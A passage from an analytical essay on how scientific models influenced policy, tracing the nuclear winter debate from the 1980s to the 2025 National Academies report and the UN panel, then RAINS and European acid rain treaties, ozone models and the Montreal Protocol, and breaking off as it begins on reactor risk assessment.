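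Other explanations do not depend on nuclear winter either. Admirers of Reagan credit his military build-up, though several former Soviet leaders have denied that it intimidated them. The Soviet economy was stagnating under the cost of its armed forces, so Gorbachev had good reason to want fewer weapons whatever he believed about nuclear winter. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons so much that it worried his advisers. Nuclear winter may have had some influence by giving the protest movement another argument, but the movement was already huge in 1982.

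| Claim | Is there a dated decision? | Had the people deciding seen the result? | Would they otherwise have decided differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress ordered studies of nuclear winter | Yes, in the defence law for 1985 | Yes, at hearings | Yes, since there would have been nothing to study |
| It changed American weapons or targeting | None on record | Yes | Probably not: the policies were older |
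| It led Reagan to the INF Treaty | Yes, in 1987 | Yes, by February 1985 | Probably not: he proposed similar terms in 1981 |
| It led Gorbachev to the INF Treaty | Yes, in 1987 | Yes, by his own later account | Unclear: notes from 1987 cite public opinion |

Scouras and colleagues likewise found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had much effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s. Its influence on Gorbachev was most likely conceptual, giving him one more reason for reductions he already wanted.

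### The quarrel over advocacy

Sagan's critics complained that he had opposed the arms race before he had a model of its effects on the climate, and that his science fit his politics suspiciously well. The publicity campaign made the complaint easy to believe. According to Scouras and colleagues, the campaign gave some officials an excuse to ignore the findings, even though most of the scientists involved stayed out of politics.

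The critics had commitments too. Edward Teller, the founder of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and a leading promoter of the missile shield, looked for ways to refute or weaken the TTAPS findings. Livermore staff helped him write a critical article for *Nature*, but in it he conceded that nuclear winter remained possible. An internal Livermore study from August 1983 had described its results as in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS, according to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). The public did not see the study for decades. If the laboratory had published it in 1983, officials would have found it harder to dismiss nuclear winter as a peace campaigner's theory.

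The boldest claims also made the theory easier to discredit. Sagan had quoted a group of biologists who could not exclude human extinction. This went well beyond the climate model, since it depended on what cold, darkness and radiation together would do to crops, ecosystems and societies. When the milder three-dimensional results appeared in 1986, Starley Thompson, who had helped produce them, said that nothing in the simulations made him think extinction was a real possibility. CBS News told viewers that the aftermath might be more of a "nuclear fall", which it called "severe, but survivable".

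Michael MacCracken, one of the Livermore modellers, thought that only the intensity of the predicted effects had changed. But the physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that much of the public concluded that the danger had been exaggerated and that they could stop worrying. The estimate had fallen from possible extinction to widespread crop failure, which sounded like good news. If the scientists had first predicted crop failure, the same 1986 results would have looked more like a confirmation.

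### Kuwait's oil fires

In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, Sagan and several colleagues warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disturb the weather and harm harvests in South Asia. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist who had long criticised nuclear winter, predicted that the smoke would stay low and rain out within days. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight, giving people a rare chance to check a forecast about smoke and climate within months. Crews put out the last of the fires in November.

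Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew research aircraft through the smoke that spring and published the measurements in *Science* in 1992. About 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day, producing some 3,400 tonnes of soot. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf, but Hobbs and Radke judged its global effects insignificant because there was less smoke than expected, it was less black, it did not rise high, and it soon left the air. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan listed the forecast among his own mistakes.

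The smoke stayed low partly because each well burned as a separate fire. The plumes mixed with cooler air and thinned before they could rise very far, and thin smoke does not absorb enough sunlight to lift itself much higher. Hundreds of city blocks burning together would release their heat over one continuous area, which could drive smoke higher. The wells also produced far less smoke. At 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, they would have taken almost 300 days to produce one teragram, whereas the National Research Council's baseline war produced 180 teragrams of smoke.

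The Kuwait oil fires showed that black smoke does not always heat up enough to rise into the stratosphere, and that Sagan had been too confident about when it would. They did not test what would happen if cities burned. Most people who watched the forecast fail on television probably did not make that distinction, and the failure gave critics of the nuclear winter theory an example that anyone could understand.

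### Why officials lost interest

The end of the Cold War was probably the most important reason that research on nuclear winter declined, but it cannot be the only one. Once a war between the superpowers seemed unlikely, its effects on the weather no longer looked urgent, and research money went elsewhere. But the decline started earlier. According to a count by Scouras and colleagues, publications on nuclear winter peaked soon after 1983 and had already dropped to one or two a year by 1987, when both arsenals were still enormous.

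Officials also had no practical way to act on the result. Sagan's remedy required every nuclear power to agree to deep cuts and trust the others to make them. Aiming away from cities was a more modest option, but the Pentagon said that it did not target populations anyway, and some officials feared that changing the targeting plans would weaken deterrence. Governments even had a reason to keep quiet about the theory, because publicising the danger might make them seem too frightened of the consequences to use their own weapons, which would weaken their threats.

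Uncertainty about smoke and the memory of the political quarrel made it easy to put the matter off, but neither refuted the theory. Studies from the early 1990s, with better models, still gave average cooling over land of 10 to 20°C after a large war. Even so, research had nearly stopped by 1994, and Congress did not order another study until the defence law for fiscal 2021.

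## The dispute over nuclear winter's severity since 2007

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, when Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Brian Toon, who had co-written the TTAPS study, and several colleagues applied modern climate models to it. Their model included an ocean that could cool and an atmosphere 80 kilometres high, and it followed the smoke for ten years. In the simulations, sunlight heated the soot, which rose deep into the stratosphere, and more than a third of it was still there after 4.6 years. Particles from a large volcanic eruption, such as Pinatubo's in 1991, absorb little sunlight, so they rise much less and last about a year.

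### Smaller wars and longer-lasting soot

In the group's best-known case, a war between India and Pakistan, Toon and colleagues (2007) assumed that each side exploded 50 bombs of 15 kilotons over crowded cities, and that each bomb burned 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. They estimated about 11 tonnes of fuel per resident. According to the National Academies, they applied the same attack to 13 countries and found that it produced between 0.85 Tg of soot in Israel and 5.22 Tg in China. In the India-Pakistan war, a total yield of 1.5 megatons, less than a three-thousandth of the TTAPS baseline, produced about 5 Tg.

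Robock and colleagues (2007) simulated the effects of putting that 5 Tg of black carbon, the part of smoke that absorbs most light, into the upper troposphere, the layer just below the stratosphere. The world cooled by an average of 1.25°C, slightly more than all the warming since 1980. Precipitation decreased by about 10 percent, and the effects lasted roughly ten years. In 1985 the National Research Council's committee had expected the effects to shrink rapidly below 40 to 50 Tg of smoke, though that figure is not directly comparable because it isn't limited to black carbon. The main new finding was how long the effects lasted, since even a thin haze can damage many harvests if it persists for years.

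Mills, Toon and colleagues simulated the case again in 2014 with a model that added atmospheric chemistry and changing sea ice. In the simulation, rain removed 28 percent of the soot before it could rise into the stratosphere, but the rest still caused a sudden drop in temperature.

Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, assumed 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons and 150 Tg of black carbon, or soot. They simulated the soot's release over both countries during one week in May and followed it for 20 years. Their model had 66 layers, compared with 23 in the 2007 model, and reached 140 kilometres up. It also let soot particles stick together and fall faster. The soot left the air sooner than in the 2007 model, but the cooling was no smaller. Average global temperature fell by more than 8°C, and much of the Northern Hemisphere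 stayed below freezing in summer. Coupe told Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, that sunlight at the surface fell by around 75 percent. Rain and snow decreased by about 58 percent.

The agreement between the two models supports the climate physics, but both runs assumed the same 150 Tg of black carbon. The TTAPS baseline had about 68 Tg, roughly 30 percent of its 225 Tg of smoke. Coupe's war had less than a tenth of the TTAPS baseline's yield but more than twice its black carbon, in part because a much larger share of the yield was aimed at cities.

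Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, extended the calculation to famine. They used the climates projected for six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, as inputs to models of crops and fisheries, and assumed that international food trade would stop. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The India-Pakistan estimate assumes more and larger weapons than the 100 bombs modeled in 2007. Both estimates also depend on how governments, farmers and traders would behave, which climate models cannot predict.

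### Los Alamos simulates the fire

These groups had all estimated the soot and placed it high in the air in their models, without simulating the burning cities. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke for the same 100-bomb war. They worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons.

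The Los Alamos group's climate model produced cooling similar to Robock's when they put 5 Tg of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres up, as he had, but the cooling nearly disappeared when they used the soot from their own fire simulation. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but only 0.20 to 0.24 Tg rose above 12 kilometres, roughly the top of the layer where weather occurs. Rain soon removed the rest. No run produced a nuclear winter, even though the group assumed that all the burned fuel turned into soot, which overstates the amount.

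The two sides therefore largely agree about what 5 Tg of soot would do in the upper atmosphere but disagree about whether it would get there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), an outside comparison from Nagasaki University, likewise traced the different conclusions to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

Robock and colleagues published a comment on the Los Alamos study, and the Los Alamos group answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). The two groups argued over five points.

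Los Alamos had based the fuel in its fire simulation on an American suburb. Robock's side objected that the centres of Indian and Pakistani cities are much more crowded and contain more to burn. More fuel produces more soot and a hotter fire, which lifts the soot higher. Los Alamos ran further simulations with more fuel and kept its conclusion.

**Firestorms and rubble.** In a firestorm, many fires merge and burn a whole area, drawing in air from all sides and driving a strong column of hot air and smoke upwards. With less fuel, a fire tends to advance as a line and its smoke stays lower. The critics said that Los Alamos had simulated the wrong kind of fire. Los Alamos agreed that the fire in its original simulation was not a firestorm, but argued that a firestorm was unlikely in South Asian city centres, where most buildings are concrete. A blast also knocks down buildings, which may bury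 material that would have burned. The National Academies later concluded that scientists understand poorly how rubble burns. A blast can put out flames but leave smouldering material that grows into a larger fire.

Strong wind can break up a firestorm, and the critics thought the Los Alamos group had used too much wind in its model. The group replied that its surface wind speed of 2.4 metres per second was low enough for a firestorm to form.

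The original fire simulation covered only 40 minutes. The Los Alamos group replied that during this early phase, a fire emits most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere. The group had fed the simulated soot into a climate model that followed it for years, so the short run did not by itself rule out the sun later heating the soot. But the fire simulation could miss soot from a fire that burned intensely for hours.

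The Los Alamos simulation used dry air. In real air, water vapour condenses as a plume rises, releasing latent heat that pushes the plume higher. Los Alamos agreed that this needed more research. It was the critics' best objection, because leaving out a source of heat is a structural error that simulating a heavier fuel load cannot correct. Tarshish and Romps stated their result in the title of a 2022 paper, *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*. But condensation also produces rain, which can wash out soot, so adding moisture to a model does not automatically favour the critics.

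### How much fuel a city would need

Researchers at a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, found that either side could be right, depending on how much fuel burned. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) also simulated 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, using one model for the individual plumes and another for the global climate. When 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, the soot quickly left the air and had no global effect. When 160 kilograms burned per square metre, in 100 simultaneous fires resembling the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The loss of sunlight lasted about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

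A rough calculation suggests that the 2007 estimate requires far more material to burn than the committee of 1985 assumed. The estimate has 100 fires of 13 square kilometres each, or 1.3 billion square metres in total, putting 5 Tg (5 billion kilograms) of soot into the upper atmosphere. That is nearly 4 kilograms of soot per square metre. The committee assumed that 4 percent of burned material becomes smoke, so even if all the smoke were soot and none washed out, about 96 kilograms would have to burn per square metre. The committee assumed that cities held 40 kilograms per square metre and that 30 of those would burn.

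| Fuel per square metre | Where the figure comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | Livermore's low case | No global cooling |
| 14 to 21 kg | Inventory of American cities | Not simulated as a separate case |
| 40 kg | Common criterion for a firestorm; also the 1985 committee's figure for cities | A firestorm becomes possible |
| About 96 kg | Needed for 5 Tg, by the calculation above | Robock's group assumed the soot's height |
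| 160 kg | Livermore's high case | Cooling, with sunlight reduced for about 4 years |
| 726 kg | Los Alamos's heaviest case | A firestorm, but Los Alamos kept its conclusion |

American cities probably hold too little fuel to produce the 5 Tg result. Toon's method gave only 1.2 Tg for an attack on American urban centres. The densest parts of Karachi or Mumbai may hold far more fuel because they house many more people per square metre, but multiplying population by a fixed amount of fuel per person is a weak substitute for surveying the actual fuel. A better inventory would not fully settle the dispute, because the Los Alamos and Livermore results also conflict at high fuel densities.

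### What wildfires can show

Wildfires are the best available test of whether smoke can rise by heating the air around it. In August 2017, a forest fire in British Columbia put a few tenths of a teragram of smoke about 12 kilometres up. Only a few percent of it was black carbon, but Coupe and colleagues recount that the smoke heated the surrounding air by about 7°C and climbed above 20 kilometres within a few weeks. The smoke from Kuwait's oil wells never got high enough to rise this way.

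The Australian fires of 2019 put 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere. Only 2.5 percent of that, or about 0.02 Tg, was black carbon, according to Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*. Models nevertheless suggest that the smoke warmed the southern stratosphere and thinned the ozone there for six months. The India-Pakistan war scenario assumes more than 200 times as much black carbon.

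These fires support Robock and Toon on what happens to smoke above 12 kilometres. They are weaker evidence in the dispute with Los Alamos, which is mainly about whether smoke from a burning city would rise that high. Forest fires can send smoke to that height, but a concrete city may burn differently, and the weather above a fire also affects how far its smoke rises.

Researchers cannot test a burning city directly, but they could measure several of the missing quantities. Toon proposed three approaches in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of his October 2026 lecture at Stanford. He suggested estimating fuel from satellite data on the type and volume of buildings, sampling the smoke of burning buildings, which he said nobody had yet done, and using aircraft data on wildfire smoke to study how smoke rises. Experiments on damaged concrete buildings would address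 the firestorm question more directly. The main Los Alamos argument would be much weaker if the buildings' contents burned fast and almost completely, while the 5 Tg estimate would be hard to defend if most of the fuel smouldered under rubble.

### The National Academies' report of 2025

In the defence law for fiscal 2021, Congress directed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American warheads, to commission an independent study from the National Academies. Robock, Toon, Reisner and scientists from Livermore spoke to the study's committee. One phase used classified information to examine estimates of the smoke. The public report came out in June 2025.

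The committee described four scenarios: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a smaller strategic exchange with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion. It thought a country would probably use about half its stockpile and aim mostly outside cities. Both assumptions imply less smoke than in the 4,400-weapon war that Coupe modeled. But they are guesses about wartime decisions, and the committee acknowledged that the real numbers could be much higher or lower.

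The National Academies committee judged how well scientists understand each link between an explosion and its consequences. It ran no models and did not estimate the temperatures, harvests or deaths that would follow any of its four war scenarios, so it gave no figure for how cold a 400-warhead war would make the world. It also left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its task.

| Link | The committee's judgement |
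|---|---|
| Targets and number of weapons | Weak, because human decisions dominate |
| Fuel and fire | Weak: data on cities are poor, and models of how fires start and spread are often inadequate |
| Rise of the smoke | Mixed: atmospheric models can largely simulate plumes but need better information about the fire |
| Climate | "Relatively robust", though models oversimplify how smoke absorbs and scatters light |
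| Ecosystems | Weak: most research concerns slow warming, not sudden cooling |
| Food, health and society | Weak, again because human behaviour dominates |

Each step in the chain adds uncertainty, so confidence in the climate models does not justify equal confidence in the famine estimates. The committee noted the paradox that policymakers most need answers about the subjects scientists understand least.

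The committee's main proposal was a series of model comparisons, in which several teams give different models the same inputs so that differences in the results reveal structural uncertainty. Climate scientists have run such comparisons for decades. The committee wanted separate ones for fire, smoke, climate and crops, each passing a high and a low estimate to the next. This would suit the present dispute well, because Los Alamos, Livermore and the Rutgers group have never had to simulate the same burning city. But the committee called its list of recommendations "daunting" and did not rank them. According to CISAC, no federal agency had developed a research programme by October 2026.

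Newer work suggests that the climate models may also give unexpected results. Cheung's team used a Canadian model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before, and simulated the release of between 12 and 24 Tg of black carbon in January. More than two-thirds of it stayed below about 15 kilometres and left the air within a year. In the first summer after the 12 Tg release, the world was about 0.4°C warmer than normal, because the heated air sent more warmth down to the ground. Cooling came later, averaging 0.2°C in years 6 to 15, compared with 0.6°C after the 24 Tg release. The model represents the stratosphere coarsely, and the warming may not appear in other models, so it would be useful to compare them.

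Zhihong Zhuo's team found that a fairly small nuclear war between India and Pakistan could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. Zhuo, of the University of Quebec in Montreal, presented the results in Vienna in May, and Le Page (2026) reported them in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*. The National Academies had warned that many ozone studies treat smoke as pure black carbon. This could overstate losses in the upper stratosphere and understate them lower down, where organic compounds in the smoke also destroy ozone.

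### The UN panel

The last United Nations study of the subject dates from 1988. The General Assembly created a new scientific panel on 24 December 2024 to examine nuclear war's effects on the climate, health, farming and the world economy, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Ireland and New Zealand proposed the panel. Only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. China voted in favour, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained.

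In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, Britain's ambassador, Riley, argued that the world had long known the facts and that a panel could not produce "new" evidence. He was right that nobody needs another study to know that nuclear war would be terrible. But an important part of the evidence is unsettled, because two American weapons laboratories disagree about whether very dense fuel would send enough soot into the stratosphere to cool the planet.

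The panel first met in September 2025. Its chair, Cetto (2025), said in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* that its 21 members had divided into three working groups, on physical effects, direct harm to people and ecosystems, and wider damage to economies and societies. They can commission research as well as review it. Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, said in April in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear* that the final report would come in 2027. In *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (November 2026), Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with arms control, still described the UN assessment as work in progress.

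### Nuclear planning and the question of money

There is no public record of any government changing its targets, warheads or doctrine because of the research since 2007, though targeting plans are secret, so an undisclosed change is possible. The publicly documented decisions are Congress's order for a study and the General Assembly's creation of a panel. Both resulted directly from concern about nuclear winter and produce more research, much like the decisions of the 1980s. The National Academies report could eventually influence planners in a less obvious way, because it recommended that the NNSA convene experts to write realistic war scenarios for climate modellers, which would bring people who know the war plans into the discussion of smoke.

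A suspicious reader could question the funding on both sides. The NNSA helped pay for the Los Alamos and Livermore studies, and a finding that a regional war would not cause nuclear winter is convenient for an agency that maintains warheads. Bardeen, Toon and colleagues (2019) named the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making foundation, as the funder of the Rutgers and Colorado research. Toon has also received an award for reducing the risk of nuclear war, which critics could take as a sign that he is committed to a cause.

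There is little documented evidence, however, that officials or scientists have dismissed either side's results because of its funding. The objections that Los Alamos answered in 2019 concerned fuel, wind, moisture and time. The funding source is also not a very good predictor of the results. Livermore had the same sponsor as Los Alamos, but its high-fuel case produced global cooling.

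## Acid rain, ozone and reactor accidents: models as working tools of government

Models of acid rain, ozone loss and reactor accidents gained a regular place in government decisions, unlike nuclear winter research, and officials still use descendants of all three. Officials relied mostly on the models' comparisons, such as which country should cut its emissions, which chemical does more harm, or which fault most needs fixing. The models' totals were less reliable, and governments sometimes overrode them.

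### How RAINS calculates the cheapest cuts

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia dissolve in clouds. In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned that pollution from other countries was making Swedish lakes more acidic. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd et al., 2019) recounts that other governments at first considered sulphur dioxide a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. An 11-country study changed their minds in 1977 with "blame matrices", tables of how much of each country's pollution lands in each other country. The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution followed in 1979, and in 1985 many of its members agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent each. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* (Hordijk, 1991) reports that they used no integrated model for that first cut.

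Equal percentage cuts for every country are easy to agree on but wasteful, because a tonne of sulphur does much more damage on granite soils, which do not neutralise acid as limestone soils do. In 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base the next agreements on critical loads, meaning the most acid that an ecosystem can receive each year without long-term damage. Each government had to map the critical loads of its own territory.

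The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna with members from both sides of the Iron Curtain, had been developing a model called RAINS since 1983. Amann, Bertok and colleagues (1992), in *Strategies for reducing sulfur dioxide emissions in Europe*, describe how it links four calculations:

1. **Emissions.** Governments' own energy forecasts, combined with the sulphur content of fuels, give each country's future emissions.
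2. **Costs.** IIASA ranked each country's options for cleaning up, such as low-sulphur fuel or filters on power stations, from the cheapest per tonne to the most expensive.
3. **Wind.** A Norwegian weather model gives the share of each country's emissions that lands in each square of a map of Europe, averaged over several years of weather.
4. **Soils.** Comparing the sulphur that lands in a square with its critical load shows how much of the land is at risk.

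Users can run the chain forwards to see what a plan would achieve. They can also fix the result they want and have the computer find the cheapest way to get there. In that mode, the problem is to choose emissions *E*ᵢ for every country *i* so as to

minimise Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*E*ᵢ), subject to Σᵢ *t*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ ≤ *D*ⱼ for every square *j*.

Here *C*ᵢ is the cost to country *i* of limiting its emissions to *E*ᵢ, *t*ᵢⱼ is the share of those emissions that lands in square *j*, *b*ⱼ is background sulphur that no country on the list can control, and *D*ⱼ is the most sulphur allowed to land there.

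Suppose sulphur deposits in a lake district must fall by 10 tonnes. A tenth of country A's emissions land there, and A can cut emissions for €1,000 a tonne. A twentieth of country B's emissions land there, and B can cut them for €400 a tonne. A would have to cut 100 tonnes, at a cost of €100,000, while B would have to cut 200 tonnes, at a cost of €80,000. The cheapest plan assigns the cut to B, even though each tonne B emits adds less sulphur to the district. RAINS solves this problem for all countries and grid squares at once.

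The early version's cost calculations left out fuel switching and energy saving, which are sometimes the cheapest ways to cut pollution.

### The Oslo Protocol of 1994

The negotiators had to decide how much damage to accept, because that could not be calculated. Reaching critical loads everywhere was not yet feasible, so they settled on "gap closure", which means removing a fixed share of the difference between the sulphur landing in a square and its critical load. If a square received 3 grams per square metre in 1990 and could tolerate 1, the gap was 2 grams. Closing 60 percent of it would bring the sulphur down to 1.8 grams.

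In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. Some governments also submitted target loads for their own land, which took account of politics and cost as well as soil. Selin (2013), in *Case Study*, a lecture at MIT, gives the main results, which come from an article that two of the RAINS developers helped write:

| Scenario | Cut in emissions since 1980 | Cost per year (billion German marks) | Ecosystem area protected |
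|---|---|---|---|
| Existing national plans | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Flat 60 percent cut | 58% | 34 | 86% |
| 60 percent gap closure | 59% | 26 | 93% |
| Protocol as agreed | 53% | 29 | 90% |
| Best available technology everywhere | 83% | 82 | 97% |

For almost the same tonnage, gap closure cost 8 billion marks a year less than the flat cut and protected more land. The final agreement fell between the two in both cost and land protected. It did worse than gap closure because governments bargained over their shares.

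The evidence that RAINS changed this treaty is very strong. Hordijk and Amann (2007) report in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* that negotiators had been set on a uniform 60 percent cut before they saw how much money targeted cuts would save. Both men led work on the model, so they have an interest in that account, but the treaty itself supports them. The *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994) requires regular recalculation of "internationally optimized allocations" with integrated assessment models. Any country whose promised cut falls short of its calculated share of a 60 percent gap closure "shall make every effort to undertake revised obligations". The negotiators had themselves asked for the numbers, and they dropped the uniform cut in the 1994 agreement.

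### The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999

The next agreement was harder to calculate because it covered four pollutants and three kinds of damage: acid, excess nitrogen in soils and water, and ground-level ozone, which harms lungs and crops. In January 1999 negotiators chose one RAINS scenario, G5/2, as their guide. UNECE's *Integrated Assessment Modelling* (1999), a progress report from the United Nations commission that runs the convention, records that they understood the scenario to be non-binding.

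IIASA ran the model, but governments kept correcting its input data. French experts got IIASA to revise its figures for ships and off-road machines, and five countries updated their data on solvents and similar vapours. Slovakia announced that its most sensitive soils could tolerate more acid than its official map showed. Because Polish sulphur blows into Slovakia, that revision would have reduced Poland's calculated sulphur cut from 76 to 65 percent. A government can therefore change how much its neighbours are asked to cut by revising data about its own soil. UNECE's report contains no sign that Slovakia intended this.

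A French expert thought the results too uncertain for setting each country's limits and called the choice of gap-closure targets arbitrary. Other experts replied that some of his evidence was out of date and that the model was the best scientific basis then available. UNECE's report added that many of the possible biases were in the same direction, so the calculated cuts were probably the minimum needed. A full uncertainty analysis would have taken years of computing, so the modellers instead changed some inputs and reran the optimisation. The emission limits hardly changed, but the extra cost fell from €8.5 billion a year to €4.8 billion when they used energy forecasts that roughly fitted the new Kyoto climate agreement.

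Belgium objected to some very expensive measures in the model's solution. IIASA tested leaving out the most expensive ones while still meeting the environmental targets. Belgium, Germany and Hungary could then emit 32,000 tonnes more sulphur dioxide between them, but other countries had to cut 813,000 tonnes more, because their chimneys stood further from the damaged land. The total cost rose by almost 40 percent.

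Governments went along with the analysis until they had to commit themselves. Amann, Bertok and colleagues (1999), in *Integrated Assessment Modelling for the Protocol to Abate Acidification*, compared the final limits with the guiding scenario and with what countries already planned to do:

| Pollutant | Cut from 1990 to 2010 under existing plans | Guiding scenario | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 62% | 73% | 63% |
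| Nitrogen oxides | 38% | 45% | 40% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 37% | 45% | 40% |
| Ammonia | 12% | 24% | 17% |

The agreed limits added about €2.7 billion a year to the cost of existing plans, less than a third of what the guiding scenario would have added. Britain accepted a sulphur cut of 84 percent when it had planned 74. Poland promised only the 53 percent cut it already expected, and Romania's limit was looser than its own plans. Gothenburg is weaker evidence than Oslo that a model influenced what governments did, although Hordijk and Amann call it the more ambitious agreement, which is true of its scope.

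RAINS was also only one reason Europe's air became cleaner. Grennfelt and colleagues report that Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80 percent or more from their peak, but in the East the large cuts came only when communism and heavy industry collapsed around 1990.

Patt (1999), in *Separating Analysis from Politics*, found that European policymakers had repeatedly looked into cost-benefit analysis of acid rain but got little use from its results. Critical loads seemed more like plain science. Using them still required political choices about which species to protect, how much of each grid square could be left at risk, and how fast to close the gap between acid deposition and the critical loads. However, delegates could make those choices without first agreeing on the monetary value of a dead lake.

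### Ozone: forecasts that would not settle

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that it was in danger from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

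Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a little chlorine destroys a lot of ozone. To find out how much, modellers had to combine this cycle with well over a hundred other reactions. The US National Academy of Sciences published successive estimates of the eventual loss if the world went on emitting CFCs at about the same rate:

| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone |
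|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The estimates changed mostly because chemists were still measuring how fast the reactions happen. In 1977, for instance, a laboratory found that one reaction between nitrogen and hydrogen compounds was many times faster than modellers had assumed, which sharply raised the predicted ozone loss. Later measurements lowered it again. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while the estimates were high. As the estimates fell, manufacturers had a good argument for waiting, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let its plans for wider limits lapse.

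In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted anything like it. The models treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases, but in the Antarctic winter it gets cold enough for thin clouds to form, and reactions on the surface of the cloud particles turn chlorine into a form that destroys ozone as soon as the sun returns. The models underestimated the problem because they left out these reactions, and ten years of refining the rates of the reactions they did include could not have revealed the omission.

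### What produced the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his history of the talks, *Ozone Diplomacy*, that the delegates worked from the global models and did not discuss Antarctica. Scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the aircraft measurements that implicated chlorine came out two weeks after the signing. Still, the hole had been in the news for two years, so it probably made the subject feel more urgent.

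The models contributed less dramatically than the estimates of the 1970s had. An international assessment, published in 1986 under the World Meteorological Organization and NASA, compiled the rival groups' results and showed that CFCs were building up quickly in the air. At a meeting in Würzburg in April 1987, modellers tested the proposed controls in several models and got fairly similar results. Negotiators no longer needed to know whether the eventual loss would be 3 percent or 16, because every model projected that ozone would fall if CFC use kept growing.

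Modellers also supplied numbers for the treaty's text. They had calculated each chemical's "ozone depletion potential", the ozone that a tonne of it destroys divided by the ozone that a tonne of CFC-11 destroys. The protocol gives CFC-113 a value of 0.8 and the fire-fighting gas halon 1301 a value of 10. A country multiplies its tonnage of each CFC by that chemical's value and has to keep the sum under its limit, so it can use more of one CFC if it cuts its use of another by enough. Much of the uncertainty about total ozone loss cancels out in this ratio, because an error in the shared chemistry affects both chemicals.

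Commercial and legal pressures mattered at least as much as the models. A lawsuit was forcing the EPA to decide on new CFC rules, and American manufacturers preferred limits that also applied to their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. The models kept attention on the issue and shaped the terms of regulation, but they probably would not have been enough without the prospect of a substitute.

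After 1987, measurements did more than models to tighten the treaty. In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern mid-latitudes, and that the winter decline was larger than models had calculated. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Their advisers compared the options mainly by calculating how much chlorine each plan would leave in the atmosphere and when the amount would drop below 2 parts per billion, roughly its level before the ozone hole appeared. This calculation was simple and did not require a prediction of ozone levels.

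The treaty included regular scientific reviews, which helped it survive as the models kept changing. Benedick, whom Selin quotes, called the result "a dynamic process rather than a static solution". Governments did not have to base the first agreement on a final number because they expected to revise it.

### Fault trees and event trees

Reactor safety meant estimating how often accidents would happen, rather than forecasting a slow change in the atmosphere. The accidents that mattered most had never happened, so engineers had no record of them and instead estimated their frequency from smaller failures that had happened, a method now called probabilistic risk assessment.

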